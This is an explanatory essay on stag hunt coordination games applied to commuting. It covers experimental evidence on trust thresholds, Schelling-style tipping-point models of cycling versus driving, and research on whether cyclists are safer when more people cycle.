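In a typical laboratory stag hunt, two people at separate computers choose between neutrally labelled options and earn money according to the result. Russell Cooper and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1992. Their players earned 1,000 points each if both chose stag, nothing for choosing stag alone, and 800 for choosing hare whatever the other did. Stag therefore had the higher expected return only if the other player was more than 80% likely to choose it. Players changed partners from round to round and overwhelmingly chose hare.

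Testing whether people respond to the threshold requires comparing games with different payoffs. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) therefore combines data from eight experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 versions of the game. It measures the "basin of attraction" of stag, which is 1 − p*, so a large basin means a low threshold. People chose stag more often when the threshold was low, and this relationship was stronger in the eighth round than in the first.

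However, the threshold left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. In versions where hare was risk-dominant, the share of people choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. Most of these versions had thresholds between 67% and 80%, so the old data could show little about choices at lower thresholds.

To fill this gap, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment at Brown University. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. Seven of the games give a good idea of the results:

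| T | S | Threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The game with T at 65 and S at 10 has the same threshold as the commuter table. In the first round, 44% of the students chose stag, which was too few to make stag the better choice against a random partner. By the last round, only 10% chose it, as one would expect of people who learn from experience.

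The result of the game with a 47% threshold is harder to explain. At first, 59% of the students chose stag, which made stag the better choice on average, but the share later fell to 40%. Averages can obscure large differences between groups. In a game with a 43% threshold, one group of students ended up choosing stag more than 90% of the time, while another fell below 20%.

In the game with T at 85 and S at 40, half the students were still choosing stag at the end, even though the threshold is 80%. Concern for others might be part of the reason. The two players' total is 180 if both choose stag, 125 if one does, and 120 if neither does, so someone who cared about the total would choose stag whatever the other did. A lone stag hunter in this game benefits the other player, unlike a lone cyclist in the commuter table.

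Choices also depended on which other games students played at the same time. When a separate group played only the game with a 62% threshold, instead of 16 games side by side, the share choosing stag rose with experience to high levels. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that many games at once were harder to think about, but giving players of a single game five options instead of two made little difference. They did find signs that the games influenced each other, as students in the first round chose stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had low thresholds.

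These experiments give good evidence that lowering the threshold makes cooperation more likely, but much weaker evidence about what people will do at any particular threshold. A modeller who has calculated how much trust a commuter needs, such as a p* of 2/3, still has to find out how much trust commuters have.

### Whether people act on what they expect

Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023), in *Which Expectations to Follow*, measured expectations directly. Their participants, mostly students in Magdeburg, played a single stag hunt with payoffs of R = 200, S = 0, T = 120 and P = 150, which gives a threshold of about 65%. They also said which option they thought their partner had chosen and how confident they were, and they earned more for accurate answers.

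Of the 142 participants in the analysis, 83% chose to cooperate. The median cooperator put the chance of their partner cooperating at 90%, compared with 40% among those who played safe. These medians fall on either side of the threshold, as expected if people choose according to the calculation. About 77% of participants made the better choice given the probability they stated, which is well above chance, but nearly a quarter did not.

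Neumann and colleagues also asked participants what they thought their partner expected them to do. These answers predicted participants' choices even better than their beliefs about what the partner would do. That makes sense in a stag hunt, since a partner who expects me to play safe has a reason to play safe too. Commuters' choices might depend both on whether they think others will cycle and on whether they think others expect them to cycle.

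A correlation between beliefs and choices doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. Someone who has already decided to cooperate may assume that other people think the same way. Neumann and colleagues varied whether participants stated their beliefs before or after choosing, and found only weak signs that the order mattered, but this doesn't rule out that choices influenced beliefs.

The 83% is also much higher than the 44% who chose stag in the first round of the Brown game, which had almost the same threshold. The number of games on the screen may explain part of the difference. The students in Magdeburg may also have been more optimistic about each other.

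### Why caution about risk explains little

Some people might choose hare because they dislike risk. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how another 70 students earned their money. In the ordinary version, 100 points were worth $35. In the new version, each point gave a one-percentage-point chance of winning $35, so 90 points gave a 90% chance. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then try to get the most points on average, even if they dislike risk. If people had been avoiding stag because of the risk, more of them should have chosen it in the new version.

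Results differed very little between the two versions, and by the last round the difference was not significant in any of the 16 games. Neumann and colleagues found something similar when they had participants choose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the stag hunt but with known probabilities. How cautious people were with the lotteries had no significant direct effect on what they did in the game, although it was weakly related to their beliefs about their partners.

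However, *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2019) found that people who described themselves as more willing to take risks chose stag more often. But the questionnaire asked about risks in several areas of life, including social relations. Someone who says they take social risks may mean that they are ready to rely on other people, which is close to what a stag hunt measures. The lottery experiments better separate willingness to take risks from readiness to rely on others, so they give stronger evidence that doubts about the other player, rather than a general dislike of risk, keep people from cooperating.

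### Quick and slow decisions

Belloc and colleagues ran an experiment mainly to test whether people cooperate more when they decide quickly. They recruited 185 students in Rome to play four stag hunts, each with a different partner, and told them nothing about the results until the end. About half had ten seconds to make each choice, and the rest had as long as they liked. Those with the time limit chose stag 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

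An earlier version of the study, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2017), in *A Social Heuristics Hypothesis for the Stag Hunt*, gives the results for each game, with both groups of students together:

| Payoffs: both stag, stag alone, hare | Threshold | Chose stag | Average payoff from stag | Payoff from hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 3 | 75% | 64% | 2.55 | 3 |
| 5, 1, 4 | 75% | 54% | 3.17 | 4 |
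| 4, 0, 2.5 | 62.5% | 68% | 2.73 | 2.5 |
| 4, 0, 3.5 | 87.5% | 42% | 1.67 | 3.5 |

The first game uses Skyrms's payoffs for deer and hare. The share of students choosing stag exceeded the threshold only in the third game, so stag earned more than hare on average only in that game. In the first two games, most students chose stag even though hare would have earned them more on average. Either they overestimated how likely their partners were to choose stag, or they were not trying to maximize their expected payoff.

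The second game adds one euro to every payoff in the first. This should make no difference, but the share choosing stag was ten percentage points lower in the second game. The students always played it after the first, so the order may have mattered more than the extra euro.

Belloc and colleagues explained the effect of the time limit with the "social heuristics hypothesis", the idea that people who decide quickly fall back on habits that usually serve them well in daily life. If cooperation usually benefits people in everyday stag hunts, quick decisions should favour stag. In support, they found that the time limit mattered mainly for students with little experience of experiments or game theory, and that the payoffs influenced choices less when time was short.

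Misunderstanding may have contributed as well. Some students correctly identified hare as the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose stag or hare. These students chose stag about 22 percentage points less often than the others, after allowing for other differences. This doesn't explain the effect of the time limit, but it suggests that some students chose stag for reasons other than trust.

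If quick decisions follow everyday habit, hurried commuters won't necessarily be more cooperative, because someone who has driven to work for ten years will quickly decide to drive.

### Trusting people and trusting expectations

In the formula, trust is the probability a person assigns to others cooperating, but psychologists and sociologists often use the word for a lasting belief that people in general are honest and cooperative. A person with this belief may still be quite sure that their colleagues won't cycle in the rain, and a suspicious person who sees a full cycle path every morning may be certain that others will cycle. The calculation uses the probability, so a survey of general trust can replace it only if there is evidence that the two are correlated.

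*Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Bosworth, 2011) reports an experiment on trust and cooperation with 80 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Before describing the game, Bosworth asked three standard survey questions: whether most people can be trusted, whether they try to be fair, and whether they try to be helpful. The students then played a stag hunt for ten rounds, changing partners each time. Two stag hunters earned $7 each, a lone one earned nothing, and hare always earned $5. Only two randomly selected rounds counted for payment. With these payoffs, hunting stag earns more on average than hunting hare only if the probability that the partner also hunts stag is above 5/7, or about 71%.

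After the first choice, the students guessed how many others in the room had chosen stag, with a small reward for close guesses. Their guesses correlated strongly with their own choices (Kendall's tau was 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1).

The survey answers predicted the guesses poorly. The guesses had a correlation of 0.19 with belief in people's fairness and 0.13 with belief in their helpfulness. Their correlation with belief that most people can be trusted was −0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

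Students who gave trusting answers chose stag more often over the ten rounds. Bosworth's model of how they learned suggests that they were readier to choose stag even when they had the same expectations as other students. If so, survey trust may partly measure something besides expectations, such as a willingness to go first. Belloc and colleagues also found that trusting students in Rome chose stag more often, but the relationship was no longer significant after accounting for willingness to take risks. Bosworth's own measure of risk-taking did not explain the results in Pittsburgh.

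Neither kind of trust was enough to sustain cooperation in the four sessions. No more than half of the students in any session chose stag in the first round, well short of the 71% needed, and all four sessions moved towards hare. The exact strength of the link between survey trust and behaviour is also uncertain, because there were only four sessions and each student's experience affected the next student's choices.

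#### Changing what people expect of each other

In *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas*, Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother changed how much people trusted each other and observed what they did. This is a stronger test than a survey, which can only compare people who already differ. The experiment involved 371 Americans in 70 online groups, most of them planned for six people.

The groups first played 15 rounds of a game in which one player could send points to another, who could either return some of them or keep everything. The researchers set the payoffs to encourage people to trust and to repay trust in some groups, and to discourage both in the others. Players trusted their partners 72% of the time in the groups where payoffs encouraged trust, compared with 40% in the others. After each round, players saw how many people in their group had trusted or repaid trust, so they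 could learn what to expect of each other.

The same groups then played a ten-round game. In each round, every player received 10 units to keep, put into a common pool, or put into a pool of their own. If the common pool reached 240 units, everyone kept whatever they had not invested. A player who put 60 units into their own pool kept the rest regardless of what the group did. Players who reached neither target lost everything.

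Lo Iacono and colleagues give an example from commuting. A driver who wants to do less harm to the climate can switch to public transport, a collective solution, or buy an electric car, an individual one. A driver can also free-ride, which means carrying on as before and hoping that other people's efforts will be enough.

The first two options resemble a stag hunt. In a group of six, a fair share of the common pool is 40 units, so a player who contributes that much keeps 60 if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. A player who relies on their own pool keeps 40 either way. If players had to commit to one of these options at the start, the threshold for contributing would be 2/3, as in the commuter table. If success required all five others to contribute, each would need to be about 92% likely to do so to reach that threshold. Contributing was less risky in the real game because players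 could change course during play, and some could contribute more than their share.

High-trust groups put about 1.2 more units per player per round into the common pool than low-trust groups did, and correspondingly less into individual pools. Their chance of reaching the common target was about 34 percentage points higher. Both kinds of group began similarly, but from the third round low-trust players put more and more into their own pools. Low-trust groups wasted 57 more units on average.

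The researchers had expected more free-riding in the high-trust groups, since there is more to gain by free-riding on people who contribute. They found almost no difference. People in low-trust groups looked after themselves at greater expense, but they didn't exploit others more. This is how people would behave if their main problem was doubt about whether the rest of the group would contribute. In a game where the main problem was the temptation to free-ride, trust might have led more people to do so.

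The researchers assigned groups to the two conditions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each group. But the first game may have changed more than expectations, since it also gave the high-trust groups 15 rounds of practice at cooperating. Those groups rated the other participants as more trustworthy, but their answers to the usual survey question about trusting people in general did not change significantly. So people can learn to trust a particular group, and cooperate more as a result, without becoming more trusting in general.

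#### Trust among commuters

The Dutch group that had studied the choice between car and train also examined trust as a personality trait. In *A Social Dilemma Analysis of Commuting Preferences*, Van Lange, Van Vugt and colleagues (1998) reported one study of public transport and another of carpooling. They defined trust as a general belief in other people's honesty and cooperative intentions, and distinguished prosocial people from self-interested ones.

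In both studies, people who were both prosocial and trusting preferred the collective option more strongly than people who were only prosocial, only trusting, or neither. Self-interested people's preferences depended more on how efficient they thought cars were.

The stag hunt offers a simple explanation. Trust matters only to people who would join in if others did, and for them it determines whether they expect others to do so.

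Van Lange and colleagues studied commuting preferences, though, and people who prefer the train sometimes still drive. They also measured trust in people generally, which in Bosworth's experiment had little to do with what students expected of the others in the room. To compare real commuters' expectations with a threshold of 2/3, a researcher would have to ask them how likely they think the people they share the road with are to cycle.

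## Extending the game from two commuters to a city

In the two-player game, a commuter's trust is a guess about what one other person will do. In a city, the payoffs from cycling and driving can both change with the number of people who cycle, so a table of four payoffs is no longer enough to describe the game.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling replaced the table with two curves. He studied choices between two options where a person's payoff depends on how many others pick each one. He began with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did, and his other examples included riding a bicycle to work.

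### Reading equilibria from two curves

Schelling's method uses a graph whose horizontal axis shows the share of people who cycle, from 0 to 100%. One curve shows the payoff from cycling at each share, and another shows the payoff from driving. Where the cycling curve is higher, drivers have a reason to switch, so the share of cyclists should grow, and it should shrink where the driving curve is higher.

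Suppose each commuter meets one random person from the city on the way to work, with the payoffs in the commuter table. If a share x of the city cycles, cycling has an average payoff of 3x and driving always has a payoff of 2, so the two payoffs are equal at a tipping point of x = 2/3. Below it, some cyclists switch to driving, which makes cycling worse for the rest, and this continues until everyone drives. Above it, the share of cyclists grows until everyone cycles.

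The tipping point is the same number as the trust threshold because the calculation is the same, but it concerns what people actually do rather than what a person expects. Schelling noted that if people choose only once, it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make the better choice. Commuters choose every day and can see how others travel, so what others did yesterday probably matters more.

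Some crossings are stable rather than tipping points. If the cycling curve starts above the driving curve and then drops below it, the share of cyclists moves towards the crossing from either side, and the city settles on a mixture of cyclists and drivers. This would happen if the city's residents were playing chicken.

Schelling also showed that a group can benefit from cooperating before it reaches the tipping point. Suppose T is 2.5 instead of 2, so that drivers gain a little when other people cycle. The payoff from driving then rises from 2 to 2.5 as the share of cyclists grows, and the tipping point moves to 80%. At 70%, cyclists get 2.1, slightly more than the 2 they would get if everyone drove. But drivers get 2.35, so each cyclist is tempted to go back to the car, and the group will shrink unless something holds its members to their agreement.

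### Why cycling can be both a complement and a substitute

Cycling is a strategic complement if it becomes more attractive relative to driving as more people cycle, and a strategic substitute if it becomes less attractive. The cleaner air that comes from more people cycling makes it neither, because drivers benefit too.

Safety is the most obvious reason to treat cycling as a complement. Each cyclist's crash risk tends to be lower where more people cycle, although researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the cyclists themselves. Drivers may get used to watching for bicycles, and every driver who switches to cycling also takes a car off the road.

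Bike shops and bike-share schemes depend on the number of cyclists more than on the share of commuters who cycle, so the size of the town matters. Schelling pointed out that some prisoner's dilemmas are really games with two equilibria but too few people to reach the better one. For example, if a bike-share scheme needs 2,000 regular riders, a town with 1,500 commuters cannot support it, but a city with 100,000 commuters needs only 2% of them to ride.

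More cyclists can also increase political support for cycle lanes and make cycling seem normal. For *Understanding bicycling in cities using system dynamics modelling*, Macmillan and Woodcock (2017) held workshops with planners, researchers and campaigners in London and the Netherlands, and compared the results with earlier work in Auckland. People in all three places described both effects, as well as safety in numbers.

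In London, though, the participants thought the effect on norms could go either way. Many of the new cyclists were young or middle-aged white men, who put up with dangerous roads more readily than most people. If cycling looks like something for the hardy, seeing more of these cyclists may not persuade anyone else that it is safe. The workshops help to identify which effects belong in a model, but provide little evidence of how strong those effects are.

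Emptier roads make cycling a strategic substitute, because each person who switches to cycling makes driving more attractive to everyone else. Schelling imagined a radio announcer who urges everyone to stay at home after a blizzard. Many people do, and those who drive anyway are pleasantly surprised to find the roads clear. If the people who stayed at home had known, they would have driven too.

Bicycles can also get in each other's way. Dutch participants in Macmillan and Woodcock's workshops worried that crowded cycle routes were making cycling slower and less safe, especially for children.

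### An invented city

The following example combines these effects. All its numbers are invented. If a share x of people cycle, let cycling's advantage over driving be

2 − 0.5x^(−0.6) − 2x.

People prefer to cycle when this is positive and to drive when it is negative.

The first term, 2, covers whatever doesn't depend on other people's choices, such as exercise and the price of petrol. The advantage would equal 2 if cycling were perfectly safe and comfortable and the roads were full of cars.

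The second term, 0.5x^(−0.6), represents the danger and discomfort of cycling. It can also include poor lanes, a lack of bike shops and the embarrassment of being the only cyclist, since these problems all ease as cycling spreads. Each time the share of cyclists doubles, this term falls by about a third. *Bicycle Helmet Laws, Safety-in-Numbers, and Bikeshares* (Pearre, 2024) uses a formula of the same form for crash risk, with an exponent between −0.75 and −0.6.

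The third term, 2x, is the benefit drivers get from emptier roads, beyond any time those roads save cyclists. It grows steadily as more people leave their cars at home.

| Share who cycle | Cost of danger and discomfort | Reward to drivers | Cycling's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.02 | 0.10 | −1.12 |
| 10% | 1.99 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| 20% | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
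| 80% | 0.57 | 1.60 | −0.17 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

Cycling and driving are equally good when about 12% of people cycle, and again at about 69%. If 11% cycle, driving is slightly better, so cyclists switch to driving until nobody cycles. If 14% cycle, cycling is better, so the share grows to 69%. It stops there because above 69% some cyclists would do better to drive. So the city has two stable states, one where everyone drives and one where about 69% cycle, with a tipping point near 12%.

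(The formula has no value when x is exactly zero, because the cost of cycling grows without limit as x approaches it. A real cost would have a limit, but everyone driving is still stable if that limit is above 2.)

Cycling is a complement on balance until about 31% of commuters cycle, when its advantage over driving is largest, and a substitute after that. The first cyclists make the roads much safer for each other, but later ones add little safety. Each car that leaves the road, however, helps the remaining drivers equally. Going from 50% to 100% cycling lowers the penalty for danger by only 0.26 but raises the reward to drivers by 1.

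Universal cycling is not an equilibrium in the invented city because a lone driver has the whole road network to themselves and is better off than the cyclists by 0.5. In the commuter table, drivers gain nothing from an empty road. If the third term were x instead of 2x, universal cycling would be stable.

The example also shows a weakness in the test for a stag hunt. People in this city would drive if nobody else cycled and if everyone else cycled, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would rather cycle when the share of cyclists is between 12% and 69%. Schelling compared this kind of choice to attending a committee meeting. Going is worth the trouble unless too few people will come for a quorum or the room will be full anyway. A survey of a real city should therefore ask what people would do at some of the shares between none and all.

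To work out which stable state people would prefer, a modeller needs both payoff curves, because a formula for the advantage gives only the difference between the two payoffs.

#### How far the result depends on the formula

Small changes can remove the tipping point. Cycling's advantage over driving never rises above 0.37, so if hills or bad weather made cycling worse by 0.4 whatever share of commuters cycled, driving would always be the better choice, and the only equilibrium would be everyone driving.

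The straight line for emptier roads is also an unrealistic simplification. In a standard traffic engineering formula, delay grows as a power of the traffic volume, so it rises steeply as a road fills. *Effect of car-centric social norms on traffic congestion in a compartmental model* (Valentine and Bizyaeva, 2026) bases its equation for car journeys on this formula and uses a power of four in its examples. With that power, taking the first tenth of cars off a full road cuts the delay by about a third.

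Suppose the reward to drivers in the invented city follows the same pattern, so that it becomes 2(1 − (1 − x)^4) instead of 2x. It is still 0 when nobody cycles and 2 when everyone does, but most of the increase now comes while few people cycle and cycling is still dangerous. Cycling is then always worse than driving, by at least about 0.49, and the tipping point disappears. Anyone judging a model of this kind should find out how its author chose the shape of the congestion curve, even if the values at both ends look sensible.

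### When published models have a tipping point

David and Foucart (2014), in *Modal choice and optimal congestion*, modelled commuters who choose between the car and public transport. When more people take the bus, the operator runs more buses and passengers wait less. Commuters differ in how much they like driving. Each one drives if that liking outweighs the fixed cost of using a car, plus any extra congestion for cars compared with buses, minus the wait for a bus.

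If buses and cars share lanes, they sit in the same jams, so emptier roads don't favour either. Waiting time then makes public transport a complement, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Buses are infrequent when most people drive, which gives people a good reason to drive, but the service is good enough to keep passengers when most people take the bus. The model can therefore have two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them, much like the two equilibria of a stag hunt on either side of a tipping point. This requires many commuters with similar tastes.

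The equilibrium with the most bus passengers is better for everyone. People who would drive in either equilibrium enjoy lighter traffic, and people who would take the bus in either have a shorter wait. Those who switch from the car to the bus would have been better off even if they had kept driving, because the roads are emptier, and they prefer the bus to that.

A tax on driving does not necessarily lead a city to switch to cycling. David and Foucart calculated the tax that makes drivers pay for the harm that one more car does to everyone else, and found that several equilibria can remain even with this tax. A government could threaten a punishing tax if too many people drive, but carrying out the threat when most people drive would hurt most of the population. Commuters know that a government that cares about their welfare would back down.

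This argument depends on the government being able to change the tax after people have chosen how to travel. A government that could commit to a tax in advance would be in a stronger position, so David and Foucart suggested handing the tax to an independent agency. Still, their model shows how two cities with similar people and equally well-meaning governments could end up with very different traffic.

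Pearre's model of cycling has three reinforcing loops: more cycling makes cycling safer, leads to more convenient routes and destinations, and pays for more bike-share stations. Cities in the model end up either friendly to bicycles or hostile to them. Pearre puts the share of trips by bicycle at about 1% in much of North America and about 50% in the world's most bicycle-friendly cities.

Pearre built the model to study helmet laws. A helmet protects the person who wears it, but the law also puts some people off cycling, and that loss feeds back through all three loops. With fewer riders, the roads become less safe and the bike-share scheme loses money, which puts off still more riders. The protection does not grow in this way. Pearre concluded that helmet laws could do much more harm than good, but warned that the results were not predictions.

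The model's two stable states are not a surprising result. As Pearre acknowledged, they arise because it has no balancing feedbacks, which would slow growth. The model leaves out the benefit of lighter car traffic, so drivers gain nothing from emptier roads. In the invented city, leaving out that benefit would move the tipping point from 12% to 10% and make universal cycling stable.

*The Societal Costs and Benefits of Commuter Bicycling* (Macmillan, Connor and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation of Auckland, where about 1% of commuters cycled. The simulation includes a balancing feedback. If more people cycled on unimproved roads, more would be injured, and the fear of injury would discourage others from cycling. Macmillan and colleagues found that including safety in numbers made the simulation fit Auckland's past injury records less well, so they assumed that this effect starts only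 once 2.5% of commuters cycle. By 2051, the simulated share of commuters who cycled reached 5% with the council's planned network, 20% with separated lanes on all main roads, and 40% with those lanes and slower local streets.

*A Ubiquitous Collective Tragedy in Transport* (2022), published in *Frontiers in Physics*, describes a model with the opposite assumption to Pearre's, that every form of transport gets slower as more people use it. Commuters gradually move to whichever forms are faster than average. Driving is the slowest option if everyone drives, and the same is true of cycling, walking and public transport, so neither universal driving nor universal cycling is stable. As long as each form of transport starts with at least one user, the city always moves towards the same mixture, in which all journeys take the same time.

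That mixture has no tipping point, but it is usually slower than it needs to be. Each person who switches to a faster option saves time but may delay others by more than they save. In one simulated example, a new form of transport attracts everyone because it is quick at first, and the average journey rises from near 20 minutes to about 100. More trust between commuters wouldn't help in this model, because even someone who expected everyone else to cycle would choose another way to travel.

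The assumption behind this result is reasonable for crowded roads and full trains, but less so for cycling in a city where few people do it. A new cyclist there hardly delays the others and may make them safer. The model measures every option in minutes and could in principle count fear of traffic as extra time, but it does not allow the time for any option to fall as more people choose it.

Cities can also get stuck in congestion even if cycling or taking the bus doesn't become more attractive as more people do it. In the simplest version of Valentine and Bizyaeva's model, every journey is by car. People start journeys at a steady rate and finish them more slowly when traffic is heavy. A jam keeps cars on the road for longer, which sustains the jam, so the same city with the same demand can be either congested or free-flowing. Wider roads could remove the congested state, but they may also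 attract more journeys and bring it back.

In a fuller version of the game with buses and trains, people's opinions of each form of transport respond to traffic and to one another. When the public pays more attention to congestion, fewer people drive, unless a strong social norm favours cars. In that case, greater attention can increase driving, because it strengthens people's existing opinions as well as their reactions to traffic.

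### When people differ

So far, everyone in the invented city has had the same payoffs. In a real city, one commuter lives two kilometres from work along a flat road, and another lives twenty kilometres away over a hill. Schelling handled such differences with another curve, which shows the share of people who would want to cycle given the share who already do. If 30% would want to cycle when 20% do, cycling grows. The equilibria are the points where the two shares are equal.

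Two more invented cities show how much this can matter. Each person has their own threshold, the share of people who must cycle before they will join in. Someone with a threshold below zero would cycle alone, and someone with a threshold above 100% would drive even if everyone else cycled. In the first city, people are similar, with thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 35%. In the second, they run from −10% to 140%. New cycle lanes then lower everybody's threshold by the same amount:

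| Reduction in everyone's threshold | Share who cycle, similar people | Share who cycle, varied people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 4 points | 0% | 28% |
| 8 points | 100% | 36% |
| 12 points | 100% | 44% |

In the first city, a reduction of 4 points has no effect, because still nobody would go first. After a reduction of 8 points, a tenth of the people would cycle whatever the others did. Once they start, 43% of people want to cycle, and once those people join in, so does everyone else.

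The varied city has no tipping point, so there is no sudden jump. Each reduction of 4 points directly persuades fewer than 3% of people, but others follow them, and the total rises by 8 points. People influence each other in both cities, and in the varied one that influence makes each improvement about three times as effective.

Real commuters vary. In Auckland, only half of all commutes were within the 6 kilometres that Macmillan and colleagues considered a practical cycling distance. *The Propensity to Cycle Tool* (2015), a planning system for England, estimates how many people in an area would cycle to work from the length and hilliness of their journeys. In its "Go Dutch" scenario, the result depends only on length and hilliness, not on how many people already cycle there. The scenario therefore assumes that there is no tipping point, whereas a model with identical commuters is more likely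 to produce one.

According to Global Tipping Points' *Positive Tipping Points*, active travel is among the behaviours with the greatest potential to tip, because it is easy to imitate and strongly shaped by social influence. But imitation alone does not create a tipping point. *Dynamics of Cycling Adoption* (Rodriguez-Canales, Frasca and Kibangou, 2025) divides a population into people who cycle, people who reject cycling and people who might take it up. Cyclists win over people in the last group, and rejecters discourage them. People also change their minds on their own. The paper proves that such a population always ends up with the same share of cyclists, whatever mix it starts with.

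In the model, each cyclist wins over the most people when there are many left to persuade. This does not produce a tipping point, which requires cycling to become more attractive, or cyclists more persuasive, as the number of cyclists grows.

Rodriguez-Canales and colleagues fitted their equations to records of trips in Stockholm from 1999 to 2023, leaving out two pandemic years. In each remaining year, the fitted share of trips by bicycle was within half a percentage point of the actual share. A model without a tipping point can therefore describe a real city well, but Stockholm may still have one. If the city stayed on one side of a tipping point for the whole period, its records would look much the same.

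## Measuring whether one person's cycling encourages another's

A city has a tipping point only if cycling becomes more attractive, relative to driving, as more people cycle. A researcher could test this by choosing ten of twenty similar towns at random and paying some residents there to cycle for a year, while leaving the streets as they are. If the unpaid residents of those towns then cycled more than people in the other ten, one person's cycling would have encouraged another's.

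The evidence is indirect. Some researchers have measured whether each cyclist is safer where more people cycle, and others whether people travel in the same way as their neighbours. Both patterns are common, but good cycling conditions could explain both. A street that is good to cycle on will tend to have many cyclists, few injuries and neighbours who own bicycles, even if no one there influences anyone else.

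### How risk changes as cycling grows

One might expect twice as many cyclists to suffer twice as many injuries. Jacobsen (2003), in *Safety in numbers*, found that injuries grow much more slowly than that. Jacobsen, a public health consultant in California, compared the amount of cycling with the number of cyclists hurt in collisions with motor vehicles, using the equation

I = aE^b.

Here I is the number of injuries, E is the amount of cycling, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Dividing both sides by E gives the risk to each cyclist:

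I/E = aE^(b − 1).

If b is 1, injuries grow in proportion to cycling and each cyclist's risk stays the same. If b is between 0 and 1, injuries still increase, but each cyclist's risk falls. With b = 0.4, doubling the amount of cycling multiplies injuries by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each cyclist's risk is 0.66 times what it was, a fall of 34%. A tenfold increase in cycling would cut the risk by 75%.

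| b | Change in injuries when cycling doubles | Change in each cyclist's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +15% | −43% |
| 0.4 | +32% | −34% |
| 0.8 | +74% | −13% |
| 1 | +100% | None |
| 1.2 | +130% | +15% |

Jacobsen's estimates of b for cycling were 0.31 across 68 Californian cities, 0.44 across 47 Danish towns and 0.58 across 14 European countries. The results for walking were similar. Jacobsen doubted that people cycle more carefully when more people cycle, and thought that roads and laws change too slowly to explain the pattern. Jacobsen therefore attributed it to drivers, who presumably take more care where they expect to meet cyclists.

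Some of these estimates are probably too low, which makes safety in numbers look stronger than it is. Jacobsen kept only California cities where the injury rates for walkers and cyclists were both above 30 per 100,000 people. This removes places with little cycling and few injuries, which flattens the slope. Errors in counting cyclists flatten it too. If a survey happens to miss half the cyclists in a town, the town will seem to have fewer cyclists and a higher risk per cyclist than it really does.

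The method also gives strange results for changes over time. Dutch people cycled more between 1980 and 1998, while annual cyclist deaths fell from 426 to 194, which gives a b of −1.9. Taken literally, doubling the amount of cycling would cut deaths by 73%. But the Netherlands was also working to make cycling safer in those years, and the calculation treats the whole improvement as an effect of the number of cyclists. In Britain, b was 1.5 from 1984 to 1999. People cycled less and deaths per kilometre fell, which is the opposite of what safety in numbers predicts.

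Later research has mostly confirmed the basic pattern. *Safety-in-numbers* (Elvik and Goel, 2019) combined the published estimates and found a b close to 0.40, although individual studies varied widely. The effect was stronger across whole cities than at single junctions. This could be because drivers develop careful habits all over town, or because cities with many cyclists have better streets.

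A single value of b may not fit every level of cycling either. Elvik (2017) found that safety in numbers is stronger where there are few cyclists, and called this counterintuitive. BikeRadar reported a similar pattern in Boulder, Colorado, where a study found relatively high risk at junctions that fewer than 200 cyclists used per day. If this is right, the first few hundred cyclists in a town improve one another's safety more than the power law implies, and later cyclists improve it less.

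### Do cyclists protect one another?

Nearly all the studies that Elvik and Goel combined compared different places at one point in time, so the two researchers did not conclude that more cycling reduces risk. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, is equally cautious. It says that drivers may behave differently when there are more cyclists, or that countries with more cyclists may have safer facilities, such as cycle tracks.

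Some critics call the pattern "numbers in safety", arguing that people cycle more once someone has made it safe. Heydari and Elvik (2022), in *Further compelling evidence for safety-in-numbers*, treat this as a serious possibility and add that reckless drivers may avoid streets full of cyclists because they can't go fast there. Those streets would then be safer even if nobody drove more carefully, and the danger would have moved elsewhere. Heydari and Elvik found that researchers on this subject hardly ever use the statistical methods that allow for such problems. Even Cycling UK, which has good reason to promote safety in numbers, concedes on its campaign page *Safety in numbers* that the direction of cause is unproven, though it suspects that it runs both ways.

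#### Following the same places over time

Comparing a place with its own past removes the effect of differences that don't change, such as hills. Aldred, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Contextualising Safety in Numbers*, did this for 202 areas of Britain, using three censuses and police records of cyclists killed or seriously injured. They compared growth in cycle commuting with growth in injuries in each area. Between 1991 and 2001, b was 0.33, so areas where cycling grew tended to become safer for each cyclist. Between 2001 and 2011, b was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so the result for the second decade is compatible with no safety in numbers.

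Safety in numbers was also too weak to make British cycling safer overall in that second decade. The number of people cycling to work rose by 14%, but the number of cyclists killed or seriously injured rose by 18%. The risk per commuter rose by 4% for cyclists but fell by 41% for pedestrians and 49% for people in motor vehicles. This was partly because cycling grew in places that were already more dangerous.

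Following the same places over time doesn't show whether more cycling causes lower risk. A council that builds good cycle tracks could both increase cycling and reduce injuries, and Aldred and colleagues acknowledged that lower risk might have led to more cycling.

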